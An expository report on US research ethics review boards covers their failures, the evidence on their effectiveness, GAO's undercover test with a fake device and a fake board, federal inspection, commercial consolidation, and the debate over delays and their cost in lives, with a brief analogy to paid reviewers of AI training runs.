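
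On 19 July 2001 OHRP suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins, which received more NIH money than any other university. OHRP had found that the university's review board did not individually discuss most new protocols at its full meetings. It began lifting the suspension within days, after the university submitted a plan to correct the problems, but many studies had to be reviewed again before they could fully resume.

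The action was drastic but had precedents. By the end of 2000, OHRP and its predecessor had restricted or suspended the assurances of nearly a dozen academic institutions, according to the National Academies' *Preserving Public Trust* (2001). The faults included poor initial and continuing review, badly trained board members and weak consent procedures. Institutions needed an assurance to receive federal research money, so the threat of losing one gave their leaders a strong reason to take their boards seriously.

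Roche's death and the suspension show that a board at a respected institution could have full legal authority and still review research inadequately. But two deaths can't establish how often boards fail, and there is no comparable list of people boards have saved, because a patient who never receives a dangerous dose has no injury to report.

### What the evidence reviews found

In 2011 Lura Abbott and Christine Grady published a systematic review of research on how boards perform. Grady said they had found 45 studies from the previous 20 to 30 years, none of which had tried to measure how effective the boards were (CenterWatch, *NIH official sees need to evaluate effectiveness of IRBs*).

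A larger search four years later had similar results. Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, screened more than 4,200 English-language titles and abstracts on research ethics review, from any country, and kept 198 articles. They found no controlled trial of any review procedure, randomized or otherwise. Only two studies tracked data over time. One followed projects that a British committee had approved between 1970 and 1978, and reported that researchers had finished 43% and abandoned 20%.

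About three-quarters of the articles assessed administrative processes, and about half reported the views of board members. Only seven, or 4%, studied research participants. Nicholls and colleagues sorted what the articles measured into 19 themes, including time, cost, membership, training and satisfaction. None was injury to participants. Their examples for the theme called "outcome" concerned the committee's decisions, such as how many negative assessments it issued.

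This research can show whether a university's board is slow or whether its members feel well trained, but not whether the board makes a trial safer for patients. The opinions it collects come mainly from people inside the system. Bell and colleagues, who sent no questionnaire to research subjects, concluded that boards provided adequate protection at a reasonable cost, largely because 98% of chairs, 93% of members and 83% of investigators agreed that their board protected subjects.

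Coleman and Bouësseau proposed measuring what happens to participants instead. They would ask whether review helps people understand a study's risks and benefits, changes their decisions about joining, improves their experience, makes research less risky, or directs it towards what the local community needs. They would also check whether researchers follow the committee's instructions. A committee could do some of this cheaply by sending participants a questionnaire, or by hiring actors to pose as volunteers and see how researchers actually obtain consent.

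### What the government has measured

GAO reported in 2023 that the federal agencies in charge, OHRP and the FDA, inspect boards for compliance with the regulations but had never assessed how effectively boards protect people. The HHS inspector general had recommended work on performance measures in 1998, and in 2011 a presidential bioethics commission asked for systematic ways to assess protections.

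Officials gave GAO several reasons for the lack of progress. There is no validated measure of how well a board protects people, and a board's own contribution is hard to isolate because the sponsor, the institution and the research staff also protect them. FDA officials said they would need additional funding for research on board effectiveness.

While revising the Common Rule, federal agencies considered making investigators report adverse events (any unfavourable medical occurrence during a study) to a central federal database. OHRP officials thought this might have allowed comparisons between boards. Many commenters doubted that reports from such varied sources would support general conclusions, and the agencies dropped the proposal. The objection was reasonable, since a board that reviews cancer trials will see more deaths than one that reviews surveys. Analysts could adjust for some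 of those differences, but without the database they have little data to work with.

Researchers have suggested indirect measures, such as sending boards mock protocols with planted ethical problems or having outsiders audit their meetings. Abdirisak's *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight* describes the first systematic analysis of ten measures of board quality, which GAO cited among its evidence that nobody had yet validated a measure of how well boards protect participants. The older Michigan data suggest that a simple score may mislead, because a board that did well on one measure was usually no more likely to do well on another. The measures included how fully boards discussed proposals, whether they monitored research, how good their approved consent forms were, and how investigators rated them.

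GAO recommended that OHRP and the FDA bring people together to examine ways of measuring boards' effectiveness, and "implement the approaches as appropriate". HHS agreed. An HHS advisory committee held two public meetings in 2023 and made recommendations that October, and a panel of experts publicly discussed four possible approaches in October 2024. GAO then marked the recommendation "Closed – Implemented", while acknowledging that HHS had not adopted any new approach. The words "as appropriate" allowed GAO to do this even though the agencies had only discussed how to measure effectiveness and had not measured it.

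### The study that could settle it

The most direct test of whether review makes research safer would be to randomly assign similar studies to board review or no review and count the injuries. For research covered by the federal rules, an institution cannot lawfully run the unreviewed studies without a special waiver, and the department head who granted it would be accountable for any deaths in them.

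A more realistic trial would compare ordinary review with a stronger version. For instance, half of all new drug protocols might receive an independent search of the medical literature before the board met. Such a search could have revealed the danger in Roche's study. Every participant would still have the protection the law requires. Doctors who did not know which protocols had received the search would later judge which injuries were serious and whether the researchers could have avoided them.

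The main difficulty is the number of projects a trial would need. Suppose harm occurs in 3% of projects under ordinary review, as in the Michigan survey, and the stronger review would reduce this to 2%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need about 3,800 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Deaths are much rarer, occurring in three of the roughly 2,100 projects for which the Michigan researchers had risk ratings. To detect a halving of that rate, a trial would need around 33,000 projects in each group. The 491 boards in Bell and colleagues' study carried out about 105,000 initial reviews between them in 1995, and many of those were of research with little risk of death.

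Researchers could use a smaller sample if they enrolled only high-risk trials, where harm is more common, or counted all serious injuries as well as deaths. They would still need hundreds of institutions to cooperate and record injuries in the same way, which is roughly what the abandoned database would have required. A trial of consent would be far easier, because every participant can take a short test of their understanding and a few hundred people might be enough. It could show whether the boards' most common intervention helps people make better decisions, though patients who understand a trial's risks can still be harmed by it.

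## Who sits on the board, who pays it and who inspects it

In 1966 the Surgeon General asked for reviewers with no vested interest in the project. Reviewers can also be independent in other ways. A board is independent of the investigator if no voting member has a stake in the study or close ties to the person running it. It is independent of the institution if its members do not work for the university or hospital that will host the study, and of the sponsor's money if neither the board nor its parent organization gains by approving the study. It is independent of its regulator if federal officials cannot tell it how to decide a particular case.

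Few boards are fully independent. Most members of a university board work for the university, which receives grant money if the study goes ahead. A commercial board has no ties to the university but depends on fees from sponsors. Federal officials seldom direct either kind of board's decisions or find out how good they are.

### The membership rules

Section 46.107 of the Common Rule requires a board to have at least five members of varied backgrounds who are qualified to review the research it usually sees. At least one must be a scientist and at least one a non-scientist. At least one must have no affiliation with the institution, either personally or through an immediate family member. The board can invite outside experts to help with unfamiliar subjects, but they cannot vote.

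One person can be both the non-scientist and the outsider. The board reviewing the heart drug trial could therefore consist of four professors from the cardiologist's own medical school and a lawyer from the town. If the non-scientist were a university administrator instead, the board could vote without its only outsider, because a quorum doesn't have to include an outsider.

Members may not take part in reviewing a study in which they have a conflicting interest, except to answer the board's questions. In a 2015 survey of board members at academic institutions by Campbell and colleagues, which GAO cites, 20% of those who reported having conflicts did not always disclose them to the board, and 25% had voted on protocols for which they had a conflict. That 20% was down from 45% in 2005. The recusal rule covers only individual members. Neither the Common Rule nor the FDA's regulations require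 a board to manage the financial interests of the organization that runs it.

*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) found 38 studies of who sits on boards around the world and what members know. Most were surveys or interviews, and 16 covered only the United States. Only a minority reported a general lack of expertise on boards, but many described gaps in complex or unfamiliar fields such as neuroscience, data science and new technologies. Outside experts helped when boards consulted them, but the studies had little data on how often boards did so.

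Scientists on a board may not listen to its non-scientists. Several studies found that scientists and doctors dominated the discussion, while lay members concentrated on the consent form and relied on the scientists for the rest of the protocol. This may be one reason boards edit consent forms much more often than research procedures. In one study, non-scientists on review boards thought they lacked expertise, whereas members of community advisory boards considered themselves experts on their communities. Some supposedly lay members were retired doctors or scientists.

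Tumilty and colleagues found few studies on how a board's membership affects its decisions, and none on what former research participants would add, so it is hard to say whether a board with three outsiders would protect patients better than a board with one.

### The growth of boards that charge for review

The first independent IRB opened in 1968. In 1981 the FDA began requiring review of trials run outside institutions, such as those in doctors' private offices, and the agency says this increased demand for independent boards. Drug companies later paid for many more trials and wanted quick decisions. The federal push for a single board in multisite studies also suited review companies experienced in reviewing for many sites.

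In 2012, independent boards reviewed 25% of the investigational drug research in the FDA data that GAO analysed. By 2021 their share had risen to 48%, while university boards reviewed 42%. FDA officials cautioned that the pandemic had restricted university and hospital research in 2020 and 2021, but the independent boards' share was already growing before then.

As the work grew, fewer companies did it. GAO found 31 organizations with registered independent boards in April 2021, and estimated that 19 were still operating them by the time of its review. WCG, formed by a merger in 2012, had since bought four more boards, and Advarra, formed by a merger in 2017, had bought three. Both belonged to private equity firms, which typically expand companies through acquisitions and then sell them at a profit. The two companies handled about 92% of the drug research that went to independent boards in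 2021, or about 44% of all the drug research in the data.

A board paid by the companies whose trials it reviews could lose business by refusing a trial. Suppose a drug company sends all 30 of its trials each year to one commercial board. The board may charge the same fee whether it approves or refuses a trial, but if it refuses one, the company could take the other 29 to a competitor it finds easier to deal with. Three experts told GAO that for-profit boards might be more inclined to approve protocols, and to do so quickly, to satisfy clients. Some companies that run these boards also sell sponsors other services, such as advice on trial design, and some have investors who own shares in companies that sponsor research.

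Defenders of independent boards point out that these boards can pay their members, meet several times a week and hire trained staff, whereas university boards rely largely on volunteers with other jobs. Some hospitals use both kinds, sending later-stage drug trials to an independent board and reviewing their own investigators' studies in-house. Five of the six independent boards that GAO interviewed barred people involved in business operations from serving as board members.

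The Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs, a private body, also accredits all the major independent boards. Its assessors visit an organization, review its policies and interview its staff, but they do not audit the board's meetings or decisions. Accreditation can therefore show that a board has a sensible policy on conflicts of interest, but not whether the board would refuse its largest client. Officials at OHRP and the FDA told GAO there was no evidence that accreditation improves a board's quality.

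From fiscal years 2010 to 2021, the FDA found violations serious enough for official action in 7% of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4% of its inspections of all boards. This is only weak evidence that independent boards give worse reviews, because the most common problems in the agency's letters to boards of all kinds concerned meeting minutes and written procedures. A board can discuss a study well and still keep poor minutes.

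### GAO's undercover test

GAO tested the system with two undercover operations between January 2008 and March 2009, which Kutz (2009) described to a House subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*. In one, investigators invented a medical device company and asked real boards to approve its study. In the other, they invented a board and waited for real researchers to hire it.

The invented device was a gel called Adhesiabloc. Under the protocol, surgeons would pour a litre of it into a woman's abdomen after an operation, supposedly to help her heal. The gel matched several of the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk. The investigators, who had no medical expertise, assembled the protocol from material on the internet and left parts of it vague. They forged the lead researcher's CV and medical licence, and falsely stated that the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale.

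The investigators sent the protocol to three independent boards, which they had chosen from an online search because the initial paperwork looked less burdensome than other boards'. The manager of one board called the protocol "awful" and asked for the results of the animal tests it mentioned. Another board voted unanimously to reject it, and one member called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". Both boards worried that the protocol did not show the gel was safe. The investigators could not answer their questions and withdrew.

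The third board, Coast IRB of Colorado, asked for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand. After the investigators rewrote the form, Coast approved the study by seven votes to none. Coast described the gel in its minutes as "probably very safe", although no animal tests existed and nobody at Coast had looked for the gel in the FDA's public database.

In the hearing record, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), subcommittee chairman Bart Stupak says that the chair of Coast's board voted for the study without reading the full protocol, relying on the doctor who had reviewed it. That doctor had written to colleagues that a lack of FDA approval would not change his recommendation. Coast advertised its speed and had sent out a coupon for a free review. It never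 charged the credit card that GAO's investigators had given it, so if money influenced this approval, it was probably the prospect of future business.

Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told the subcommittee that the operation was an illegal fraud. He said Coast had never received a fake study before and had no reason to expect one. He also produced an opinion from toxicologists that there was no sound scientific basis for calling the gel's ingredients unsafe at the proposed dose. But Coast had obtained this opinion only the day before the hearing, about five months after its board approved the study. Coast later admitted that its system had "vulnerabilities", ProPublica reported.

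The FDA concluded that Coast had not properly determined whether the study's risks were reasonable or whether the design minimized them. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009), Coast agreed to review no new FDA-regulated studies and to allow no new subjects into existing ones. Coast was overseeing about 300 studies by some 3,000 investigators. The FDA did not specifically know that any of these studies lacked adequate protections. Coast then decided to close and to transfer its trials to other boards, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*.

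In the second operation, investigators created a fake board with a website, a mailbox and a three-legged dog named Trooper as its president. They advertised "Fast Approval!" One real company sent in a protocol, asking to add a clinic to continuing trials that involved invasive surgery. Its research coordinator later said that the low price and quick turnaround had attracted the company. Kutz said that the fake board could have let the work begin at the clinic without registering with any federal agency, because the trials were privately funded and did not involve an FDA-regulated product.

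The investigators registered the board with HHS anyway, and HHS listed it in an online directory. They then named it as the reviewer for their fake device company, and HHS approved the company's assurance, so the company could have applied for federal research money. HHS generally registered any board that listed five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone unaffiliated. It did not check whether the members existed. The regulations required HHS to consider whether a board was adequate before approving an assurance, but OHRP's director said this would take more staff. Three employees were handling about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month. OHRP later warned on its website that neither registration nor an assurance meant it had evaluated a board's competence.

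A test of three boards cannot show how common bad reviews are. Even if GAO had picked the boards at random, one approval out of three would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the share of boards that would approve the study. GAO instead chose boards with light paperwork, which may have favoured careless ones. It also approached no university boards, so the test cannot show whether commercial boards are worse.

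The test showed that a working board with federally funded clients could unanimously approve a dangerous study. The forgeries only partly excuse Coast, because the other two boards also failed to question the fake CV and licence but still saw that the protocol offered no evidence of safety. The false claim of FDA clearance mattered more, because Coast's board took it as a reason to skip a risk assessment. An FDA official testified that a device this risky should also have gone to the FDA before any trial.

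### Shopping for a board

A company that truly wanted to test the gel could have ignored the two boards that objected and started work with Coast's approval. This practice, called board shopping, can defeat the veto even when most boards are competent. If each board independently had a 90% chance of catching a particular dangerous protocol, a sponsor that tried up to five boards would have a 41% chance of getting an approval.

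The FDA announced in 2002 that it was considering a rule requiring sponsors and investigators to tell a board about any earlier reviews. It withdrew the plan in 2006, so disclosure to a second board still depends mainly on guidance. MM&M, a medical marketing magazine, reported that board shopping came under scrutiny again at the 2009 hearing.

A disclosure rule would help only if a board had already refused the study. A sponsor that went straight to a lenient board would have no refusal to disclose. The real company that approached GAO's fake board because of its price and speed did not need to try other boards first.

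Consolidation leaves sponsors with fewer boards to shop among. But it also makes more trials depend on the same few companies, so a lapse at WCG or Advarra could affect far more patients than Coast's did.

### Federal inspection

The FDA and OHRP both inspect boards. The FDA's inspections are usually routine, while OHRP's are more often in response to a complaint. GAO compared the two agencies' inspections for fiscal years 2010 to 2021.

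| | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections completed | 1,599, or about 133 a year | 88, or about 7 a year |
| Routine inspections among them | 1,469 | 29 |
| Coverage each year | About 13% of organizations with boards | Less than 1% of boards |
| Typical evidence | Up to 3 protocols, up to 12 months of minutes, interviews | 30 to 50 studies, at least 6 months of minutes, interviews, and one or two board meetings |

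OHRP aims to conduct three or four routine inspections a year, but it completed one each in 2018 and 2019 and none in 2020 or 2021. Its officials told GAO that recent routine visits had not uncovered major systemic problems. GAO doubted that so few visits could offer much reassurance. Over the whole period, 52% of OHRP's routine inspections found that the board had broken at least one rule. Many of these breaches may have been minor, but a rate that high is a reason to inspect more boards.

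The two agencies rarely punished boards. The FDA restricted eight in those twelve years, for instance by stopping them from approving new studies. OHRP restricted none, a marked change from its suspensions around 2000.

Even when an inspection finds a problem, it may not prevent the next one. The FDA had inspected Coast in July 2007 and sent it a warning letter. According to a summary in Global Key Solutions' *FDA Warning Letter*, an inexperienced member had conducted an expedited review of an advertisement that the full board had already refused. Coast approved the gel the following year.

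The regulator sometimes reaches its judgment too late to help a study's subjects. From 2004 to 2009, researchers at 22 sites compared two ranges of oxygen levels in premature infants. OHRP began inspecting the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, in 2011. In 2013 it found that the university's board had approved consent forms that left out foreseeable risks, including a possibly higher risk of death in the lower-oxygen group. OHRP then suspended its compliance actions while it developed guidance on which risks to disclose, and that guidance was still unfinished in January 2023.

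The agencies choose which boards to inspect partly by how many protocols each one reviews, but those numbers are unreliable. One organization with eight boards reported their combined total for each board, which overstated their average workload eightfold. In December 2025, HHS told GAO that OHRP had drafted a new registration form, which still needed leadership approval, and was working on a better way to choose boards for inspection. OHRP said that staff cuts had slowed its work on the registration data, and HHS expected the cuts to affect OHRP's inspection planning too. Before the cuts, OHRP's compliance division had only three or four people.

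The FDA has made more progress. It found in a review completed in May 2024 that independent boards handled about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. Inspecting every board once every five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times what the agency could manage. It therefore plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years and to set no fixed schedule for the rest. As of December 2025, it was still sorting boards into types, partly to carry out this plan, and was writing down its procedures.

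Inspecting each organization that runs independent boards every five years is a sensible use of the FDA's limited staff. There are about 19 of them, so the FDA would need to make only around four visits a year. But five years is a long time between visits to a company that oversees a large share of the country's drug trials, especially if inspectors look at only three protocols.

### A reviewer that an AI developer chooses and pays

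An AI developer that hired a company to approve its training runs would create the same conflict of interest, probably in a stronger form. WCG and Advarra serve many sponsors and can survive losing one. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so a reviewer with five such clients would risk a fifth or more of its income each time it refused to approve a client's training run.

Drug companies also have a reason to avoid a careless board. When Coast's reviews proved inadequate, its clients could not enrol new patients in their FDA-regulated trials. An AI developer would have little reason to prefer a strict reviewer unless a regulator could similarly halt runs that a discredited reviewer had approved.

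A board can charge for its services and still review honestly, as the two that objected to GAO's gel did. The greater danger is letting the developer pick the reviewer and replace it after a refusal. An in-house reviewer would not solve this, because its members would work for the company whose run they were judging. An inspector who reads only a reviewer's policies and minutes will learn little about its judgment. GAO learned more about Coast by sending it a study it should have refused.

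## Delay, cost and inconsistent decisions

Researchers complain that review takes too long and costs too much, and that boards disagree about the same study. A trial that runs at many hospitals can have all three problems at once, but the evidence is much stronger for some complaints than for others.

### How long review takes

Reported review times depend on which steps are counted. The usual measure runs from the day a researcher submits a protocol to the day the board gives final approval. The University at Buffalo's *Median IRB Review Times* uses this measure, and the university notes that it includes the time researchers spend answering the board's questions.

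That time can be a large part of the total. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (Hunter, 2015), which defends research regulation, reports that applications in New South Wales spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012. The committees had the application for 45 of those days, and the researchers had it for the other 32, presumably to make the changes the committees wanted.

The usual measure also leaves out the work before submission. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one quality improvement study through 14 US boards. The boards took 14 days on average to approve it, but investigators at each site had taken 45 days on average to submit it. Patel and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions and differing readings of the regulations may have slowed the investigators down, in which case the review system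 caused part of the delay before submission.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster review, describes an extreme case in which a researcher waited two and a half years for approval to study a rare disease using only samples already in a biobank. The university made the investigators work through a staff "IRB writer", who took six months to produce a first draft and then sent it through rounds of contradictory edits. An independent board that later saw an anonymized description thought the study would almost certainly have been exempt, and estimated that it could have made that decision in about seven days for $1,105. Because an advocate chose this case, it doesn't show how often such delays happen.

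Boards are slow for fairly ordinary reasons. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) examined 807 trials at five University of California campuses and identified workload as one factor in approval times. *Improving the process of research ethics review* (Page and Nyeboer, 2017) adds incomplete applications, poor screening by staff and members with competing commitments. Page and Nyeboer consider six weeks, give or take two, a reasonable target. At 77 days in total, the New South Wales committees missed that target badly, though they nearly met it if one counts only the days they had the application.

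### What review costs

The direct cost of review is small compared with the cost of most medical research. Jeremy Sugarman and colleagues collected figures from academic medical centers for a 2005 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Bioethics Today's page *Jeremy Sugarman* reports that a board's operating costs ranged from about $171,000 to $4.7 million, with a median of about $742,000. Each review cost around $400 at centers that handled many protocols and $600 at those that handled few. Prices have risen since then, but the $1,105 quoted for the biobank study is still less than 0.2% of the average standard NIH research grant, which the Institute for Progress puts at $664,000 a year.

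Investigators with federal grants rarely see a price for review, because universities pay for their boards out of the overhead they charge on every grant. The Institute for Progress found that the fees 44 research universities charge industry sponsors are similar to those of three independent boards.

Waiting can cost a hospital far more than the fee, because it may have to pay research nurses who cannot yet enrol anyone. A flu vaccine trial that misses the autumn may lose a year. Hardly anyone has measured these losses. Silberman and Kahn (2011) looked for evidence that boards burden research and found it convincing only for studies at several centers, where each local board reviews the same protocol. They also noted that the United States had no national system for gathering such evidence.

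### One protocol, many boards

The clearest way to study disagreement between boards is to send them all the same protocol. Multisite studies do this for other reasons, and their organizers sometimes publish the results. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* reports on one such study, and Relias Media's *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* reports on a larger one at 68 US hospitals. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* concerns an observational study of brain injury, in which doctors recorded treatment without changing it. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* describes two protocols that researchers submitted to 34 boards in all.

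| Source | Days to a decision | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* | Median 114, range 1 to 535 | Some centers needed a second, local review |
| Relias Media, 68 US hospitals | Range 1 to 303 | Most boards used expedited review, some called the study exempt, and 17% sent it to the full board |
| Patel and colleagues, 14 US boards | Mean 14 | 12 used expedited review and 2 the full board; 11 sites required documented consent |
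| *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, 34 boards | Median 38.5, range 0 to 130 | No board objected to either study |

Review times can differ even when boards agree, since one board may have met the day after the protocol arrived and another may have been short of staff. The differences in level of review are more troubling, because US boards all work from the same federal definitions. Patients at the 68 hospitals faced much the same risks, yet some boards thought the study needed almost no review and others took it to a full meeting. Expedited reviews, which are supposed to be lighter, took longer than full ones.

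Disagreement about substance is harder to judge. Hunter describes a study in five countries whose researchers complained that an overzealous committee had hampered the New Zealand arm. Hunter says it could equally be that only the New Zealand committee had noticed the risks. The facts of the case don't settle which is right. This is a fair point about risk, where reasonable people differ, but it is a weaker excuse when boards reading the same regulation can't agree on whether a study is exempt from it.

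### Counting the lives lost to delay

If review delays a trial that leads to a life-saving treatment, some patients die who would otherwise have lived. The simplest estimate of these deaths multiplies the number the treatment would prevent each year by the years of delay. Christie and colleagues tried a version of this for Australia, where cancer killed 36,000 people a year and survival was improving by about 1%, or 360 people, annually. Ethics review had delayed one cancer trial by about two months, a sixth of a year. They concluded that such delays led to about 60 deaths a year.

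Simon Whitney, a physician, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, published a more careful method in 2011, using the ISIS-2 trial as their example. ISIS-2 tested aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase in about 17,200 people in 16 countries who had just had heart attacks. It enrolled patients between 1985 and 1987, and the two drugs together cut vascular deaths over five weeks by 42%. Britain supplied 6,000 of the patients and the much larger United States only 400. British doctors could obtain consent by mentioning that the patient would be taking part in research, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form describing the risks, the benefits and their rights. Rory Collins, one of the trial's leaders, blamed the American consent rules for the difference in enrollment.

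Whitney and Schneider estimated the resulting deaths in the United States as follows:

lives lost = eligible patients per month × reduction in the risk of death × months of delay × increase in the share of patients treated

About 19,633 American heart attack patients a month were eligible for the treatment, which lowered their risk of dying by 5.6 percentage points. Almost no American cardiologist had used it before the trial, and some patients still went without it afterwards, so the share who received it rose by about 75 percentage points. On these figures, the treatment would prevent about 9,900 deaths a year, and an eight-month delay led to about 6,600 preventable deaths. Hunter reports the published estimate as 6,538, and the small difference presumably comes from rounding.

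The eight months come from a comparison with Britain. American hospitals enrolled 12 patients a month and British ones 177. If the Americans had matched the British number, the trial would have finished about eight months earlier. Collins had assumed six months, which lowers the estimate to about 4,900 deaths. If American hospitals had instead matched Britain's rate per head of population, it would have finished 20 months earlier, and the same formula gives about 16,500 deaths. The estimated death toll depends heavily on a guess about how many patients American doctors would have enrolled under different rules.

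### Whether the calculation holds up

The formula holds only if the treatment works, which nobody knows when the protocol reaches the board. Suppose the cardiologist's heart drug would prevent 1,200 deaths a year if it worked but has only a one in ten chance of working. A month's delay would then lead to an expected 10 deaths, rather than the 100 that the formula gives. ISIS-2 is a famous example because it succeeded so well, and Whitney and Schneider acknowledged that such trials are rare.

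Hunter goes further and says that delaying a trial with negative results causes no deaths. That is mostly true, except when the trial would show that a widely used treatment kills people. Delaying such a trial also causes deaths, because doctors could have stopped using the treatment sooner.

The calculation also assumes that review caused the delay. In ISIS-2, the eight months came from slow enrolment after the trial had begun, not from waiting for a board, and American doctors may have had reasons other than the consent rules for enrolling few patients. Whitney and Schneider thought Collins's explanation plausible but admitted they could not prove how much of the delay the consent rules had caused.

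Board review is one of several things that can delay the start of a trial. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan for speeding up American trials, states that board approval, contract negotiations and other requirements can add up to 13 months before the first patient enrols. It also gives an average of 380 days between a company's request for an early meeting with the FDA and its application to test a new drug in people. A faster board would bring the trial forward if the hospital waits for board approval before starting on the contract. It would make no difference if the two run at the same time and the contract takes longer, for example five months compared with two for the board's review.

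The last assumption is that review improved nothing. Hunter objects that researchers ought to obtain informed consent whether or not regulations require it, so the time it takes should not be counted against regulation. On this view, only procedural delays count, such as waiting for a meeting or repeating a review that another board has done, and much of the ISIS-2 delay would be left out of the calculation.

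This objection is a good reason to reject the figure of 6,538, but it doesn't justify the American consent form. A person having a heart attack can't be expected to study 1,750 words, and the Michigan survey of the 1970s had already found that most consent forms were hard to read. A doctor could have explained in a minute or two that this was a trial, that the drug might cause bleeding, and that the patient could say no. This would have respected the patient more than the British practice did, and probably slowed enrolment less than the American one. If that conversation is the baseline, only the extra delay caused by the longer form counts against the rules.

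Hunter's other main argument is that researchers work on something else while they wait for approval. A laboratory that finishes four trials a year will still finish about four if each one spends two months in review, so it should save about as many lives. But each result would still reach doctors and patients up to two months later than it could have. Hunter has shown that review need not reduce the amount of research, but not that delay is harmless.

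A complete calculation would also subtract the deaths that boards prevent, which nobody has measured. The method can therefore show that a few months' delay may lead to a great many deaths when a treatment is very effective and the disease is common, but it cannot show whether the whole system causes more deaths than it prevents.

### Whitney's case against the system

According to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Whitney nonetheless concludes in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023) that the stricter oversight in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands by preventing studies that would have saved lives.

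The second number is possible, since two or three delays as harmful as Whitney and Schneider's estimate for ISIS-2 would be enough to reach it. But it relies on a few very large examples and on attributing most of the delay in each to the rules. The first number is even harder to support. Known deaths in research are few, but boards may be part of the reason, since some researchers drop a dangerous procedure before they submit a protocol. Critics who complain that nobody has measured the benefits of review can't assume those benefits are close to zero.

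Whitney had made a similar argument about premature infants in a commentary in *Pediatrics*. Whitney wrote that while the review system held up SUPPORT, a trial of oxygen levels, doctors knew less than they could have about how to save babies from respiratory failure, blindness and death. OHRP later faulted the trial's consent forms for leaving out a possible risk of death. Boards can evidently delay a trial for a long time and still approve a poor consent form, so the length of a review is a bad measure of how much protection it gives.

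According to Astral Codex Ten, the book blames the lawyers, regulators, politicians, journalists and hospital administrators around the board members, rather than the members themselves, for making caution the safest course.

### Why a board may be too cautious

Suppose the board reviewing the heart drug is unsure about a side effect. If it approves the trial and a patient dies, reporters will ask who approved the study, and federal inspectors may read the minutes. If it instead spends three months asking for more data on a drug that turns out to work, some heart patients elsewhere will die without it. Nobody will be able to identify them, and their families will never hear of the board. The Common Rule also sets no deadline for a decision.

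A board that cared equally about both groups of patients would weigh the two mistakes by the number of people each might kill, but one that worries about blame will give much more weight to the first. Even unselfish members may do this, because they have a specific duty to protect the volunteers in the trial.

The Institute for Progress argues that the federal suspensions of research around 2000 made this worse. Inspectors at the time often focused on procedural lapses such as poor documentation, so universities hired full-time compliance staff to make sure inspectors would find nothing missing. The sociologist Sarah Babb argues that boards increasingly served to protect the institution from losing its federal money.

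This explanation has limits. Boards seldom refuse studies, so they mostly express caution through questions, edits and postponements. A commercial board that depends on sponsors has a reason to be lenient, as Coast's approval of the fake gel suggests. OHRP restricted no boards between 2010 and 2021, so universities may be guarding against a threat that has largely faded.

### One board for many sites

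Hunter agrees with the critics that duplicate reviews should end. A second board may notice a danger that the first missed, but its objection protects only the patients at its own hospital unless it reaches the other sites. Since 2018, NIH has required a single board for the multisite studies it funds. The Common Rule's similar requirement took effect two years later.

Central review had encouraging but mixed results in INVESTED, an NIH-funded trial of flu vaccines in heart patients. Sites that handed over review obtained approval in an average of 81 days rather than 121, according to the Institute for Progress. But they also reported higher initial costs and more paperwork, because the process was new to them. Some sites agreed to rely on the central board but still carried out parts of their own review.

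Hospitals must formally agree to rely on an outside board, and this can take a long time. NIH supports a standard agreement called SMART IRB, which many institutions have signed so that their lawyers don't have to negotiate a new one for each study. But *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study* reports that, among 85 sites, those using the SMART IRB agreement took longest both to settle the local arrangements and to get the single board's approval. The sites were not assigned at random, so the agreement may not have caused the delay. Average times for the local step also differed by more than 100 days between regions of the country.

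In the European brain injury study, central review did not always save time. The median wait was 98 days where one approval covered the whole country and 189 days where other hospitals had to add an extensive local review. Hospitals that needed only their own board's approval waited a median of 50 days, so a central board may be slower for the first site even if it spares dozens of others from repeating the work.

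The US single-board requirement does not cover drug company trials without federal money, so each site's board may still review the same document. The FDA proposed a single-board rule for these trials in September 2022 and has not finished it. In June 2026, HHS wrote that the FDA was "considering rulemaking". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) expects the rulemaking to build on the 2022 proposal. BioCentury's *Tracking FDA’s TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) notes that formal rulemaking can take more than a year.

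### Settling changes in one round

A board can also save time by inviting the investigator to its meeting and agreeing on changes there. If members want the consent form to warn more clearly about bleeding, the investigator can propose a sentence and they can vote on it the same afternoon. Otherwise, the board has to send a letter, the investigator has to revise the form, and the board may have to meet again a month later.

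In New South Wales, settling every change on the spot could have cut the average review from 77 days to about 45. The actual reduction would be smaller, because some requests require new calculations or a literature search. A board also should not agree to a risky procedure just because the investigator is in the room and everyone wants to finish. There is much less reason to delay decisions on the wording of consent forms, which is what boards change most.

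### Letting researchers choose their board

The Institute for Progress wants to give federally funded investigators the right to choose any properly registered outside board. Their universities would have to accept that board's review and could not repeat it. Universities would also have to stop paying for their own boards out of overhead. Investigators would then see the price of each review and could compare it with the alternatives, and slow boards would lose work to faster ones.

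The evidence that independent boards are faster is weak. The Institute's main comparison uses records from one Veterans Affairs medical center in 2009–2011 and times published by an independent board. The two sets of figures cover different years, the studies may have differed in difficulty, and the independent board is a company with a reason to publish flattering numbers.

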